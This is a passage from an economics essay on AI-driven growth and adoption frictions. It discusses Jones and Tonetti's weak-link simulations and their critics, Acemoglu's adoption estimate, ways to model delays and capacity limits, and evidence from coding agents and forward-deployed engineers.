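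### Two simulations of the next decades

These calculations fix the share of tasks that AI does. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which that share grows over time. Firms spend part of their output on research, which improves machines, and they give a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs less than a worker. Automation raises output, which funds more research. Workers immediately move to the remaining tasks.

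To set the speed, the economists estimated how quickly machines had taken over work in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each one machines did at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Combined with productivity data, these estimates imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

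That estimate is fragile. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the lower limit falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. It would help to have human researchers make the same list independently. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times.

In the slow simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Income per person grows by 2.0% a year at the start and about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than they would be under constant growth. In the fast simulation, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income means the equations no longer describe a real economy, and some limit outside the model would apply first.

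The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American trend. It is therefore more useful as a test of how much weak links slow growth under extreme assumptions than as a forecast from today's economy.

Each simulation has three versions, for different assumptions about the last few tasks:

- If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve.
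- At 0%, the human share shrinks forever without quite reaching zero. Growth in the slow simulation then climbs over centuries towards 19% a year, and in the fast simulation it explodes.
- The −3% case is only a mathematical device, since a share of tasks can't be negative. It means that machines become good enough to do every task by some definite date, after which growth explodes in both simulations.

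In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. A forecaster who accepts its speed doesn't need to know whether machines will ever look after a dementia patient through a bad night, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples of a task that will probably stay human for decades. In the fast simulation, whether growth explodes by 2060 depends on whether machines take over such tasks.

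The results have also changed between drafts. An early version had output 4% higher by 2040 and a possible explosion some time after 2100. In slides from 1 May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gave a newer fast simulation in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%.

Growth can be fast even when the last stage of automation is slow. In the model in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using AI produces data that improve it. The final tasks always take a long time to automate, yet growth still explodes once firms can build up capital, while wages stagnate.

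### The critics

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 11 March 2026) discusses the early version. Coey considers it a sound account of past automation but thinks that nothing in it is specific to AI. He points out that one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task in the model, whereas companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. Companies had the same incentive in the past, so the historical rate already reflects its effects. But the reward for removing a bottleneck grows as the tasks around it become cheap, so Coey's point gets stronger as AI improves. He also notes that the model can't represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular, because it doesn't distinguish AI ideas from other ideas.

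Coey also objects that AI may change the research process itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the parameter ϕ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. They set it at −2, meaning that ideas get much harder to find. Coey suggests that AI could raise ϕ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model can be used to test how much this would matter. Its long-run behaviour depends on Φ, the strength of the loop from output to research to better machines and back to output. As people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth explodes only if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one.

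Raising ϕ from −2 to −1.5 would lift the slow simulation's Φ to 1.14, so a small change is enough to cross the threshold. A higher σ would do it too. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, a σ of 0.5 puts Φ at about 1.3. But crossing the threshold does little for the coming decades. They give a rough formula for the time to the explosion:

years = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

With Φ at 1.14 and growth at 2%, the formula gives a wait of more than 350 years. For an explosion within about 50 years, Φ would have to be around 2 and ϕ about −0.4. The formula probably understates the wait, since it gives 23 years for the fast simulation, which actually takes about 40. Coey is right that these parameters matter, but AI would have to change them a great deal to overturn the slow result for this century.

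Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment. Machines in the model already replace people completely at the tasks they take over, so digital workers would help only by covering more tasks. They might well cover those extra tasks all at once, whereas in the slow simulation machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Finally, he suggests that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, with better AI making the people faster. This can raise output a lot, but the person's part then becomes the weak link, as the expert's review time did in the GDPval comparison.

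The blogger Bayesian Investor, writing about a later draft with σ at 0.2, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. That would include rewiring a building or running a kindergarten, two more of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

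This last claim goes too far. If energy becomes the scarce input, σ still determines how much its scarcity holds back everything else. But the scarce input can then grow faster, because people can build power stations faster than they can improve human workers. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links such as energy will remain after 2030, and says that Jones and Tonetti's model, with the blogger's assumptions, should produce growth similar to the blogger's own forecast. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do the physical tasks. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI, which supports the blogger's view, but most of that evidence comes from work on a screen, whereas a robot has to work reliably in other people's buildings.

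### Whether a friction is a weak link

Commentators often use weak links to explain why AI is spreading slowly. Conversable Economist lists organisational and political change among the possible O-rings, and the blog Future Economist describes the weak-link model as a point about obstacles to deployment. Jones (2025), in his San Francisco Fed talk *AI and Economic Growth*, treated slow adoption and bottlenecks separately. He presented it as a lesson from economic history that new technologies take decades to spread, partly because firms must redesign their work around them, and he raised bottlenecks as a point about AI.

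Frictions that recur with every use fit the model. Somebody has to check an AI's draft, clean a robotaxi or sign off a scan each time, and no amount of extra drafting makes up for a missing check. However, some of these tasks are new, and the model's list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that when tasks are complements, adding new ones could easily reduce output. A rough way to include checking is to count it as work that AI did not take over. If checking needs 15% of the inputs that the cognitive work used to need, AI in effect takes over 28% of the economy rather than 33%. With σ at 0.3 and everybody moving, the gain falls from 78% to 61%.

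Ownership frictions don't fit these models. The cutters in Sialkot had no reason to want the new die, but they were not a scarce input, and the die needed no extra task that would have limited output. A model in which each firm always chooses the cheapest method leaves out such cases.

The model also omits one-off costs and delays. In it, a factory owner would have installed a motor on every machine as soon as that was cheaper than the shafts, without paying for a new building, and a bank wouldn't have to wait for a court to decide who is liable for an AI agent's purchases. Such obstacles can postpone the gains for years, but they don't permanently limit output, because the new building or the ruling is needed only once.

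Past delays enter the simulations indirectly. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to allow for the share of farms that had adopted a machine, so their automation rate measures use rather than invention. The slow simulation therefore already includes frictions of the historical size, and a forecaster who added a further delay for them would count them twice. The fast simulation includes only the frictions of the computer industry, whose firms make the technology themselves. Applying its pace to the whole economy assumes that hospitals and building sites will reorganise as quickly as chip makers did.

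## Putting frictions into a forecast

Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume that AI will spread at the pace of past technologies. A forecaster who doesn't expect this has to add the frictions to the model separately. Some published forecasts use a single number for all the frictions. Others include costs for building AI but none for the firms that use it.

### The 23% in Acemoglu's forecast

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu makes one of the most cautious forecasts in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that firms will automate, and the average cost saving per task, as in the three-factor formula. He takes about 20% of tasks as exposed and assumes that firms will automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of each automated task, which is about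 14.4% of its full cost because tasks also use equipment and buildings. He therefore forecasts that productivity will rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over the decade.

The 23% serves as an adoption rate, but it comes from a study of costs. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, an American firm could do more cheaply with a computer than with its staff.

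They began with O\*NET, the US government's database of tasks in about 1,000 occupations, and picked out 420 vision tasks by hand. In an online survey, they asked people who knew those jobs how accurate the work had to be and how much it would cost to collect more training examples. From the answers, they estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to match the accuracy of an acceptable worker. They then compared this cost, over five years, with the pay of the staff who spend part of their day on the task.

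Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system costs $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, whatever the task. At their discount rate of 5%, this comes to about $2.9 million over five years, before any spending on data or computing. Their example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That time costs about $14,000 a year in wages, or some $65,000 over five years. On the same figures, and counting benefits as well as wages, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to cover the engineering, which Svanberg and colleagues call the *minimum viable scale*.

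Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 0.4% of pay, or 23% of the vision-task total. The median employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost none of the vision tasks are worth automating. The 23% estimate is fairly stable when one cost assumption changes at a time, and never rises above 33%. It would be 49% if data and computing were free and only a small engineering team were needed, and 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole country.

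Acemoglu uses the 23% in a ten-year forecast, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at the costs of the time. In their simulations, firms would want to automate half of vision work by 2026 if costs halve every year, but still less than half in 2042 if costs fall by 10% a year.

Language tasks may also be much cheaper to automate than vision tasks. A small insurer doesn't need a $1.8 million project to have a chatbot draft letters, because the vendor spreads the cost of the model over millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language models transfer better between uses and that text is cheaper to collect than images, though they expect firms to keep paying for some adaptation. If Acemoglu had used 49%, his estimated gain would have been 1.4%, and with 88% it would have been 2.5%.

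The figure also leaves out systems that do only part of a task. Svanberg and colleagues counted a system only if it was good enough to replace the person at that task, but a cheaper one that handles the easy cases could pay for itself sooner. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares full with partial automation, using a finer measure of difficulty that includes the number of judgements a task needs and the number of possible answers to each. Helping a zoologist identify animals may take one judgement with 500 possible answers, while another task may take 20 judgements with two possible answers each. The initial estimates of difficulty came from ChatGPT, so people who do the jobs need to check them.

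These corrections would raise Acemoglu's number, but there is also a reason to lower it. Firms don't always automate a task as soon as it is worth automating. In Sialkot, the new die would have paid for itself in 43 days at the median firm, yet hardly any firms used it. Svanberg and colleagues say that resistance to change and the cost of selling to many separate firms would slow the adoption of shared systems. The 23% is therefore too low an estimate of what will be worth automating by the mid-2030s, but firms may have automated less than 23% by then.

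### Adjustment costs in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* does have an explicit friction. It makes computing power more expensive the faster the world tries to add it, because chip factories take about two years to build and need specialised equipment. If *x* is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, then

actual cost ÷ normal cost = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)

The parameter *a* (2 by default) is roughly the number of years it takes to expand without strain, and χ (4 by default) sets how steeply costs climb beyond that. With these values, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times. Other capital, such as buildings and machinery, has a gentler penalty that rises with the square of investment.

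These costs delay the supply of AI but barely capture its adoption. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the amount of computing power used in training, and AI does a task as soon as that is the best use of the available computing power. The model leaves out steps such as an insurer cleaning up its records or persuading a claims manager to use AI. The *GATE* paper's list of limitations includes retraining periods, job searches and regulations that would reserve some occupations for people.

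A user of the model could imitate slow adoption by raising the FLOP gap, a parameter that sets how much more computing power it takes to go from automating the first new tasks to automating all of them. But this would represent the friction as a shortage of capability that a larger training run would remove, and a larger training run would not supply the billing code a hospital is waiting for.

### The Congressional Budget Office

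Official forecasters have cautiously begun to include AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036, according to AEI, a think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that this would make output 1% higher in 2036 than without AI. CBO (2026) lists the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. Yet CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows growth averaging only 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, partly because other factors, such as lower immigration, reduce it.

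A gain of 1% is compatible with very different views of adoption. The three-factor formula gives about 1% if 20% of output is exposed, firms use AI in 17% of the exposed tasks and it saves 30% of their cost. It also gives 1% if those figures are 40%, 10% and 25%. In the second case AI is far more capable and firms use much less of what it can do, so much more growth would be left to come after 2036.

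Central bankers have described the frictions without quantifying them, so a forecaster who agrees with them still has to decide how the frictions change the forecast. In a February speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Governor Michael Barr said that the depth of adoption was unclear. He cited a McKinsey finding that most businesses using AI were still experimenting with it or running pilots, and said that the full gains might require costly experimentation.

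### Four ways to model a friction

Suppose AI can do none of a group of tasks at first, and better models let it do another 10% of them each year, so that after ten years it can do them all. Without frictions, use would rise just as fast. Frictions can change this path in at least four ways, and which one a forecast should use depends on what is causing the delay.

A *fixed delay* means that firms start using AI for each task a set number of years after it becomes able to do it:

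use in year t = capability in year (t − delay)

With a three-year delay, nobody uses AI until year 3, and then use rises as fast as capability, by 10 points a year. From then on, the gap between use and capability stays at 30 points until capability reaches 100%. A fixed delay is a reasonable model of procurement rules, regulatory approval, or a bank waiting for a court to decide who is liable. If models improve twice as fast, use also rises twice as fast, after the same three-year delay.

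A *recurring friction*, such as checking or cleaning, stops people from using AI for tasks where the savings don't make up for everything a use requires. If savings vary as in the earlier example, where a tool saves up to 10 minutes, two minutes of checking per use would put people off AI for 20% of tasks. Use would then rise by 8 percentage points a year and stop at 80%. If a better checking tool cuts the time to 1 minute in year 5, use jumps from 40% to 45% almost at once, since nobody has to rebuild anything. A fixed delay produces such jumps only if capability jumped earlier.

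A *one-off cost* makes large firms move first, because they can spread it over more work. Suppose that redesigning a group of tasks costs $3 million and saves $2,000 per employee per year, and that firms want their money back in three years. A firm then needs at least 500 employees:

smallest firm that adopts = one-off cost ÷ (yearly saving per employee × years allowed)

Only a tiny share of firms are that big, but they employ about half of American workers. Use would therefore rise by roughly 5 points a year at first. The rise would speed up as suppliers copied the new design and the cost fell, or as better models raised the saving. Cutting the cost to $300,000 would bring in firms with 50 employees.

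Some evidence supports this pattern. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms employed 18% of workers. Agrawal and colleagues note that large firms were also more likely to adopt advanced internet software early. The link between size and adoption doesn't prove there is a one-off cost, though, because large firms also have more varied work and are more likely to have at least one use for AI.

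*Limited capacity* means that an economy can reorganise only so much work in a year, because only so many managers, engineers and trainers know how to do it. If it can reorganise 4% of its tasks a year, AI use rises by 4 percentage points a year as long as there is a backlog, however fast the models improve.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | In use with a 3-year delay | In use with capacity for 4 points a year |
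|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In year 5, the delay and the capacity limit give the same use and the same backlog of 30 points, so a survey taken that year couldn't be used to distinguish them. By year 13, the economy with the delay has finished adopting AI, while the one with limited capacity is barely halfway. If the models improved at twice the speed, AI could do all the tasks by year 5. The economy with the delay would then finish in year 8, but the one with limited capacity would still finish in year 25.

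A lot therefore depends on whether capacity stays fixed. Suppose that a bigger backlog attracts more people to the work of reorganising, so that every year firms clear a third of it:

yearly rise in use = (capability − use) ÷ 3

Use then reaches about 26% in year 5 and 71% in year 10, which is close to the path with a three-year delay. The backlog levels off at 30 points, because the third of it that is cleared each year then equals the 10 points that AI adds. Consulting firms and software companies will surely expand if customers are queuing, so assuming permanently fixed capacity is too pessimistic for most industries. But some of the people needed are hard to train quickly, as American hospitals found when they adopted electronic records in places with few skilled staff.

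*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a labour market with limited retraining capacity, so workers who lose their jobs to AI have to queue for retraining. If a country can retrain 100,000 people a year and AI displaces a million evenly over ten years, nobody has to wait. If AI displaces the same million in three years, 700,000 people are still in the queue at the end, and the last of them will wait another seven years. Some give up and leave the labour force, and each new arrival makes the wait longer for those who come after.

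In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, shortening the transition by 70% raises the share of displaced workers who leave the workforce for good from 8% to 26%. For the faster transition to be worth it, AI's remaining gain in labour productivity at full adoption would have to be at least 12% counting only market output, or 7.2% if the value of time spent not working is included. These model results depend on the assumed retraining capacity. Both thresholds are well above the 1% gain that CBO expects by 2036, although CBO's figure presumably stops far short of full adoption. A capacity limit can therefore make fast adoption harmful, which a fixed delay or a recurring cost wouldn't do.

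Ownership frictions don't match any of the four forms well. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study that found American insurers adopted the internet faster if they owned their sales agents. Independent agents could sell a competitor's policy to a customer whom the insurer had paid to attract, so the insurer had less reason to build the system. Because the delay depended on a contract, a forecaster could separate firms where the party paying for the technology also benefits from firms where another party does, and give the second group a longer delay that ends when the contracts change.

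Real firms face several of these frictions at once, and the effects don't simply add up. With a three-year delay and enough capacity to raise use by 4 percentage points a year, use would be 28% in year 10. It would be 70% with only the delay and 40% with only the capacity limit, so removing the capacity limit would gain 42 points and removing the delay would gain 12. A forecaster who included every friction at full strength could easily overstate their total effect, for instance by counting the months a firm waits for its IT department as both a delay and a shortage of IT staff.

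### What past lags can supply

The numbers in these examples are invented. The classic source of real ones is Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began planting in the 1930s. Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with it in each area:

share planted = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(c + b × year))

Each curve has an *origin* (the date when adoption got going, set by *c*), a *slope* (*b*) and a *ceiling*. Of the frictions above, a fixed delay moves the origin, a recurring cost lowers the ceiling, and limited capacity flattens the slope. A curve takes 4.4 ÷ *b* years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so hybrid corn's range of 4 to 12 years corresponds to values of *b* from about 1.1 down to 0.37.

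Griliches found that origins differed between areas largely because breeders had to develop a suitable hybrid for each climate and seed companies entered the most promising markets first. Slopes and ceilings differed partly because some farmers stood to gain more from switching than others. All three numbers depended on profits and were not fixed properties of the technology. An AI forecaster can estimate profits separately for each industry. Software companies will probably build AI for insurance claims long before they build it for piano tuners, and offices that save more per task will probably adopt it faster.

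Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's 2010 study covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The typical country already uses chatbots, whereas a 45-year lag would put their first use there in the late 2060s.

The average lag is misleading for AI. It starts at invention, so it includes the years when the technology was still bad, as when tractors couldn't work in corn. It also covers countries that were poor or had no electricity grid, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already have. And it measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, which is a poor guide to how much of the country's work it does afterwards. AI took months to arrive, and most of the remaining delay is in how deeply people use it.

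A single technology can have several adoption lags. With the internet, rural workplaces led in email and city workplaces led in more complicated software. Agrawal and colleagues argue that adoption depends on a technology's particular benefits as well as the cost of reorganising around it. If so, forecasting AI adoption with a lag from electricity or the PC means assuming that AI has the same benefits as the older technology, as well as the same frictions, and there is no reason to expect the benefits to be the same.

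AI's own adoption curve avoids this problem but covers too little time to determine the ceiling. S-curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% both perfectly fit the comparable Census figures for American businesses, from November 2025 and October 2026. At the end of 2027, the first curve gives 38% and the second 35%, a difference that a change in the survey's wording could hide. At the end of 2030, they give 73% and 47%.

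### Data that could fix the numbers

Other data could narrow this down, and each of the four forms needs a different kind.

A forecaster can estimate a delay from dates alone. AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, for example, got a billing code almost three years after its FDA authorisation. The forecaster could collect both dates for every medical AI product and use the median gap as the delay for regulated medicine. The sample has to include products that never got a code, or the delay will look too short.

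To estimate a recurring friction, researchers can time people as they prepare a task, check the result and correct it, across enough tasks to show how the time saved varies. Software logs could do this with little effort for office work, although they miss the time people spend deciding whether to trust a draft.

Large American businesses are well ahead of the rest in using AI, according to the Census figures. If the one-off costs of adoption explain this gap, small firms should catch up when a vendor starts selling a ready-made version of what the large firms built for themselves. Such a product should make less difference if large firms are ahead just because they have more kinds of work.

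If adoption is limited by the capacity of the people who can redesign workflows, their fees should rise, firms should have a growing list of approved projects that nobody has started, and use should not respond when the models improve. Use of coding agents grew rapidly after the models improved in 2025 and 2026, which is evidence against a tight capacity limit in software development, although code review did hold back output. A forecaster who sees the same response in insurance or accounting should drop the capacity limit there, or at least loosen it.

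AI companies have some of the most useful records because they can see what customers do with a model, including how deeply they use it, which a yes-or-no survey can't show. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on ChatGPT records, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) covers the uneven spread of AI between companies and places. But each company sees only its own customers. If a bank moves its work from ChatGPT to Claude, the change will look like a bank giving up on AI in OpenAI's records and like rapid adoption in Anthropic's.

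### Friction as an excuse

A friction term can explain any disappointing result. If firms use AI less than a forecast predicted, the forecaster can assume a longer delay, and someone who always thought AI was overrated can't prove that the delay isn't the cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the current evidence fits both sides. ChatGPT's record uptake suggests low barriers, while the lack of an economy-wide effect could mean slow integration or the early part of a productivity J-curve.

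In the example above, suppose a forecaster in year 5 sees that AI can do 50% of the tasks and firms use it for 20%, and settles on a delay of three years. That implies 30% use in year 6. If use turns out to be 22%, the delay has to be 3.8 years to fit. If use is 24% in year 7, the delay has to be 4.6 years. Each new delay fits past use, but the forecast for the following year is still wrong. A delay that keeps growing suggests that a fixed delay is the wrong form and that capacity is limiting use. Another possibility is that the tests were too easy and AI could never do 50% of the tasks, in which case the forecaster should lower the estimate of capability and leave the friction unchanged.

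To avoid this, forecasters can commit themselves in advance by publishing the form of the friction, its size, the data series that will measure the result, and the result that would make them abandon their explanation. In the example, someone who expects a fixed delay would predict 30% for year 6, and someone who expects a capacity limit would predict 24%. It may be worth waiting to test them until a year when a much better model comes out, because that is when their predictions differ most.

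It also helps to publish a version of the forecast without the friction term and compare the errors later. The term adds at least one adjustable number, so it will nearly always fit past data better, and only new data can show whether it improves the forecast. The comparison should also be able to show that the term is too large. Forecasters recently expected much less revenue from AI companies than those companies earned, so adding a delay could make an already pessimistic forecast less accurate.

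CBO made its prediction in advance, but 0.1 points a year is too small to check against productivity figures, which move by much more than that for other reasons. Svanberg and colleagues give readers more to check. They tested their measures on past data, which explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations from 2010 to 2020, against 10.7% for the best of the earlier measures. This is weak support, since very few firms had vision systems in those years and something else about the jobs probably explains the link.

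Their simulations are a better test because they date from 2024. If system costs halve every year, half of vision work should be worth automating in 2026, and much less if they fall more slowly. Someone could now repeat the costing at today's prices to find out how fast costs fell, then visit firms above the minimum viable scale to see how many have installed a system. If costs fell fast and the firms still haven't installed one, the years since each firm crossed the threshold would give a direct estimate of the delay.

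## Whether AI can remove its own frictions

A delay estimated from past AI projects may be too long for later ones, because AI can do some of the work that held those projects up. Earlier technologies could not do this kind of work; an electric motor could not help design a new factory, and AT&T's switching machines could not teach the public to dial. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a browser or a database to carry out multi-step tasks, can write instructions, move records and program connections between old and new systems. Some people therefore expect AI to spread far faster than electricity or the PC did.

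### Devices and networks that people already have

Manufacturers had to buy motors and wait for utilities to make power cheap, but most offices can start using AI in a browser. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes these figures from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They doubt that the figures show AI spreading faster, because PCs were expensive and people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

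In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that access to a tool doesn't reliably predict its use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Nearly a year after it gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Later events support the other side, though. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI removed a convenience friction for hundreds of millions of people with one software update, which makers of motors or ultrasound scanners could not have done.

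For office work, existing phones and computers remove most of the delay in getting AI, but they do much less to deepen its use. They help less where AI needs new equipment, such as the cameras that family clinics needed for AI eye diagnosis.

### Agents that do the installation

An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to the payment system and find out which of a claimant's three addresses on file is current. An agent can read the payment system's manual, write the program that connects to it, and compare the addresses with recent letters. This sort of work made the move to client/server computing expensive, and it consists largely of programming, which AI does especially well.

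Staff who don't program have begun to use agents too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. The paper also compares how much of people's AI use went through Codex rather than ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June, measured in output tokens, the small units of text that a model writes.

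| Group | Used Codex at all | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who never ran two agents at once (one week in June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |

All three groups had the same product, so its capability can't explain differences this large. Johnston and colleagues attribute them to things such as access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work. Some of the gap has other causes, since OpenAI's staff face no limits on use and people who join an AI company presumably like AI. Token counts also overstate the gap in useful work, because an agent writes a lot of text on the way to an answer. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely did not do 13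 times as much legal work.

The speed of the change at OpenAI is more informative. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April Codex produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%, while the company was running training sessions. In June the share was still 1.9% for the average legal user in outside organisations. Johnston and colleagues point out that it is easy to try a new way of working with an agent, whereas a factory owner who wanted to try unit drive had to rebuild. OpenAI's example suggests that a department can change its habits within months if the tool is free, the managers want the change and colleagues can help, but few departments elsewhere meet all three conditions.

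Agents also can't read what nobody has written down, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. An agent can find a rule that insurance claims above $5,000 need a second signature, but it may not learn that everyone phones one particular adjuster about flooded basements.

This may be why AI companies have started sending *forward-deployed engineers* to work inside their customers' businesses and build the AI product into the customers' systems. The software company Palantir invented the role. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that postings for it on the job site Indeed rose more than 800% in nine months of 2025. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, which uses a different set of job adverts, reports that postings rose more than fifteenfold in a year. Both increases started from a low base.

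In May 2026 OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion and bought Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 such engineers (OpenAI, 2026). The engineers first look for where AI could be most valuable to a customer, then pick a few workflows with its managers and connect the models to its data, tools and controls. A second purchase in July brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

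Anthropic founded a similar firm with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others. It has about $1.5 billion in backing, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems lack the staff to build such systems. Parekh (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the firm, now called Ode, has roughly 160 engineers.

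This hiring looks like evidence against agents that install themselves. OpenAI, whose own staff use Codex for nearly everything, would have little reason to buy a consulting firm if Codex could do the installation alone. But the engineers use agents as well. Amazon committed $1 billion to an installation unit in its cloud business, AWS, and said that agents speed up every phase and cut projects "from months to days", while people check and guide the work. Even so, teams of five or six engineers will stay with a customer for about 45 days. According to CIO Dive, the agents are meant to keep running after the engineers leave. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, notes that such engineers also have to "navigate internal politics", which is hard for software to do.

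The less time engineers spend with each customer, the more customers they can serve. A team that stays 45 days can do eight projects a year, so Ode's 160 engineers, in teams of five, could do about 256. AWS describes its workforce for such projects as "numbering in the thousands", according to Quartz (2026). With 3,000 people in teams of the same size, AWS could do 4,800 projects a year. The United States has about 20,000 firms with at least 500 employees, and each has many workflows to redesign. If better agents cut the stay to 15 days, the same people could do three times as many projects. In the earlier example of limited capacity, an economy could reorganise only 4% of its tasks a year while AI became able to do another 10%. Tripling the 4% to 12% would remove the backlog.

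Agents reduce the cost of a redesign by less, because much of the work isn't technical. Suppose a $3 million redesign consists of $1.8 million for connecting systems and cleaning data, $700,000 for retraining, and $500,000 for legal and security approval. If agents make the technical work 90% cheaper, the total falls to $1.38 million. If the redesign saves $2,000 per employee per year and has to recover its cost within three years, as assumed earlier, the smallest firm that would adopt has 230 employees instead of 500. Even if the technical work were free, the minimum would be 200 employees.

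### The comparison with a new employee

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people blame frictions for what AI still can't do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that companies hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and each recruit takes months to learn the job, whereas an AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, share what it learned with its copies, and come from a model the company had already vetted. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to fit into the economy immediately, as skilled immigrants do. If AI matched human workers, Patel concludes, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

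Patel put this to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview. Amodei agreed that current AI does not match human workers but said frictions are real too. His example was Claude Code, which any developer can set up easily. A large company still has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks, persuade its leaders to spend perhaps $50 million, and organise the rollout to 3,000 developers. He also said many large customers liked it enough to take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. Amodei has an interest in both parts of this answer because he sells the product, but the answer fits the rapid uptake of coding tools.

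The comparison with hiring leaves out the fact that societies have already dealt with much of the friction of employing people. A recruit arrives with references, a bank account and a legal identity, and courts know how to handle theft by an employee. Companies don't yet have such arrangements for agents. Skilled immigrants don't fit in immediately either where mistakes are dangerous. An experienced surgeon who moves to the United States generally has to pass exams and repeat years of supervised training before operating. A security team may also refuse, for good reason, to let an AI worker read every file.

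Patel's argument from revenue is weaker now than when he made it. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for their models to be as capable as knowledge workers. He puts the world's wages at over $50 trillion, and a ten-thousandth of that is $5 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about twice that by the end of 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion. Revenue also understates how much work AI does when it is cheap. A model that does $10 worth of work for $1 earns its maker only a tenth of the wages it replaces.

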